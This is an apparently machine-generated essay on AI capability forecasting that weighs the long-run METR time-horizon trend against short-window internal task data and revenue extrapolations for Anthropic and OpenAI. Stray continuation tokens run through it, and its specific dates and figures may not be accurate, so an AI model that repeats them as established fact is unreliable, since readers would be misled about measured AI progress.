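In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam comes close to saying that forecasters should ignore the trend in the METR chart, which he considers badly misleading about current abilities and future growth. From June to October 2026, the length of real internal OpenAI tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of the chart implied.

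Naam objects mainly to the choice of trend. If the threshold is real research work, a forecaster needs a trend measured on real research work, and a benchmark trend may give the wrong date even if it never breaks. Naam wants forecasters to use OpenAI's and Google's data instead. But four months of data is a short span for measuring a slope. At a doubling time of four months, the expected growth over that period is only one doubling, which is about the error in one of METR's estimates.

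Over longer periods, simple trend lines have often forecast better than the breaks along the way would suggest. On METR's old suite, GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds in February 2019 and GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, a doubling time of 203 days. Extending that trend gives about 155 minutes in November 2025. For two models released that month, METR's January table gives old-suite horizons of 173 minutes (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 162 in earlier data) and 289 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5). The trend reaches 289 minutes in May 2026, only six months after Opus 4.5 did, even though horizons had grown more than fiftyfold since GPT-4.

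A forecaster who used only recent data in early 2024 would have done far worse. A line fitted to the horizons of GPT-4, its November 2023 version and Claude 3 Opus has a doubling time of nearly three years and reaches 289 minutes in about 2038.

The long line's success is partly hindsight, because METR didn't measure any time horizons until 2025 and a different pair of models would give a different line. The line also did well because the stall of 2023 and the fast growth that followed roughly cancelled out. If the faster rate since 2024 lasts, the line will underestimate time horizons by more each year.

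Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and by April 2026 that trend had continued past $10 billion. If it held, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of the year, according to the AI Futures Project's replies to comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasters found that hard to imagine, since OpenAI had more compute but would reach only $60 billion if its own trend continued, but they had no confident alternative forecast. By August they expected growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. They based this prediction on judgement, and the data they cited did not yet show the slowdown.
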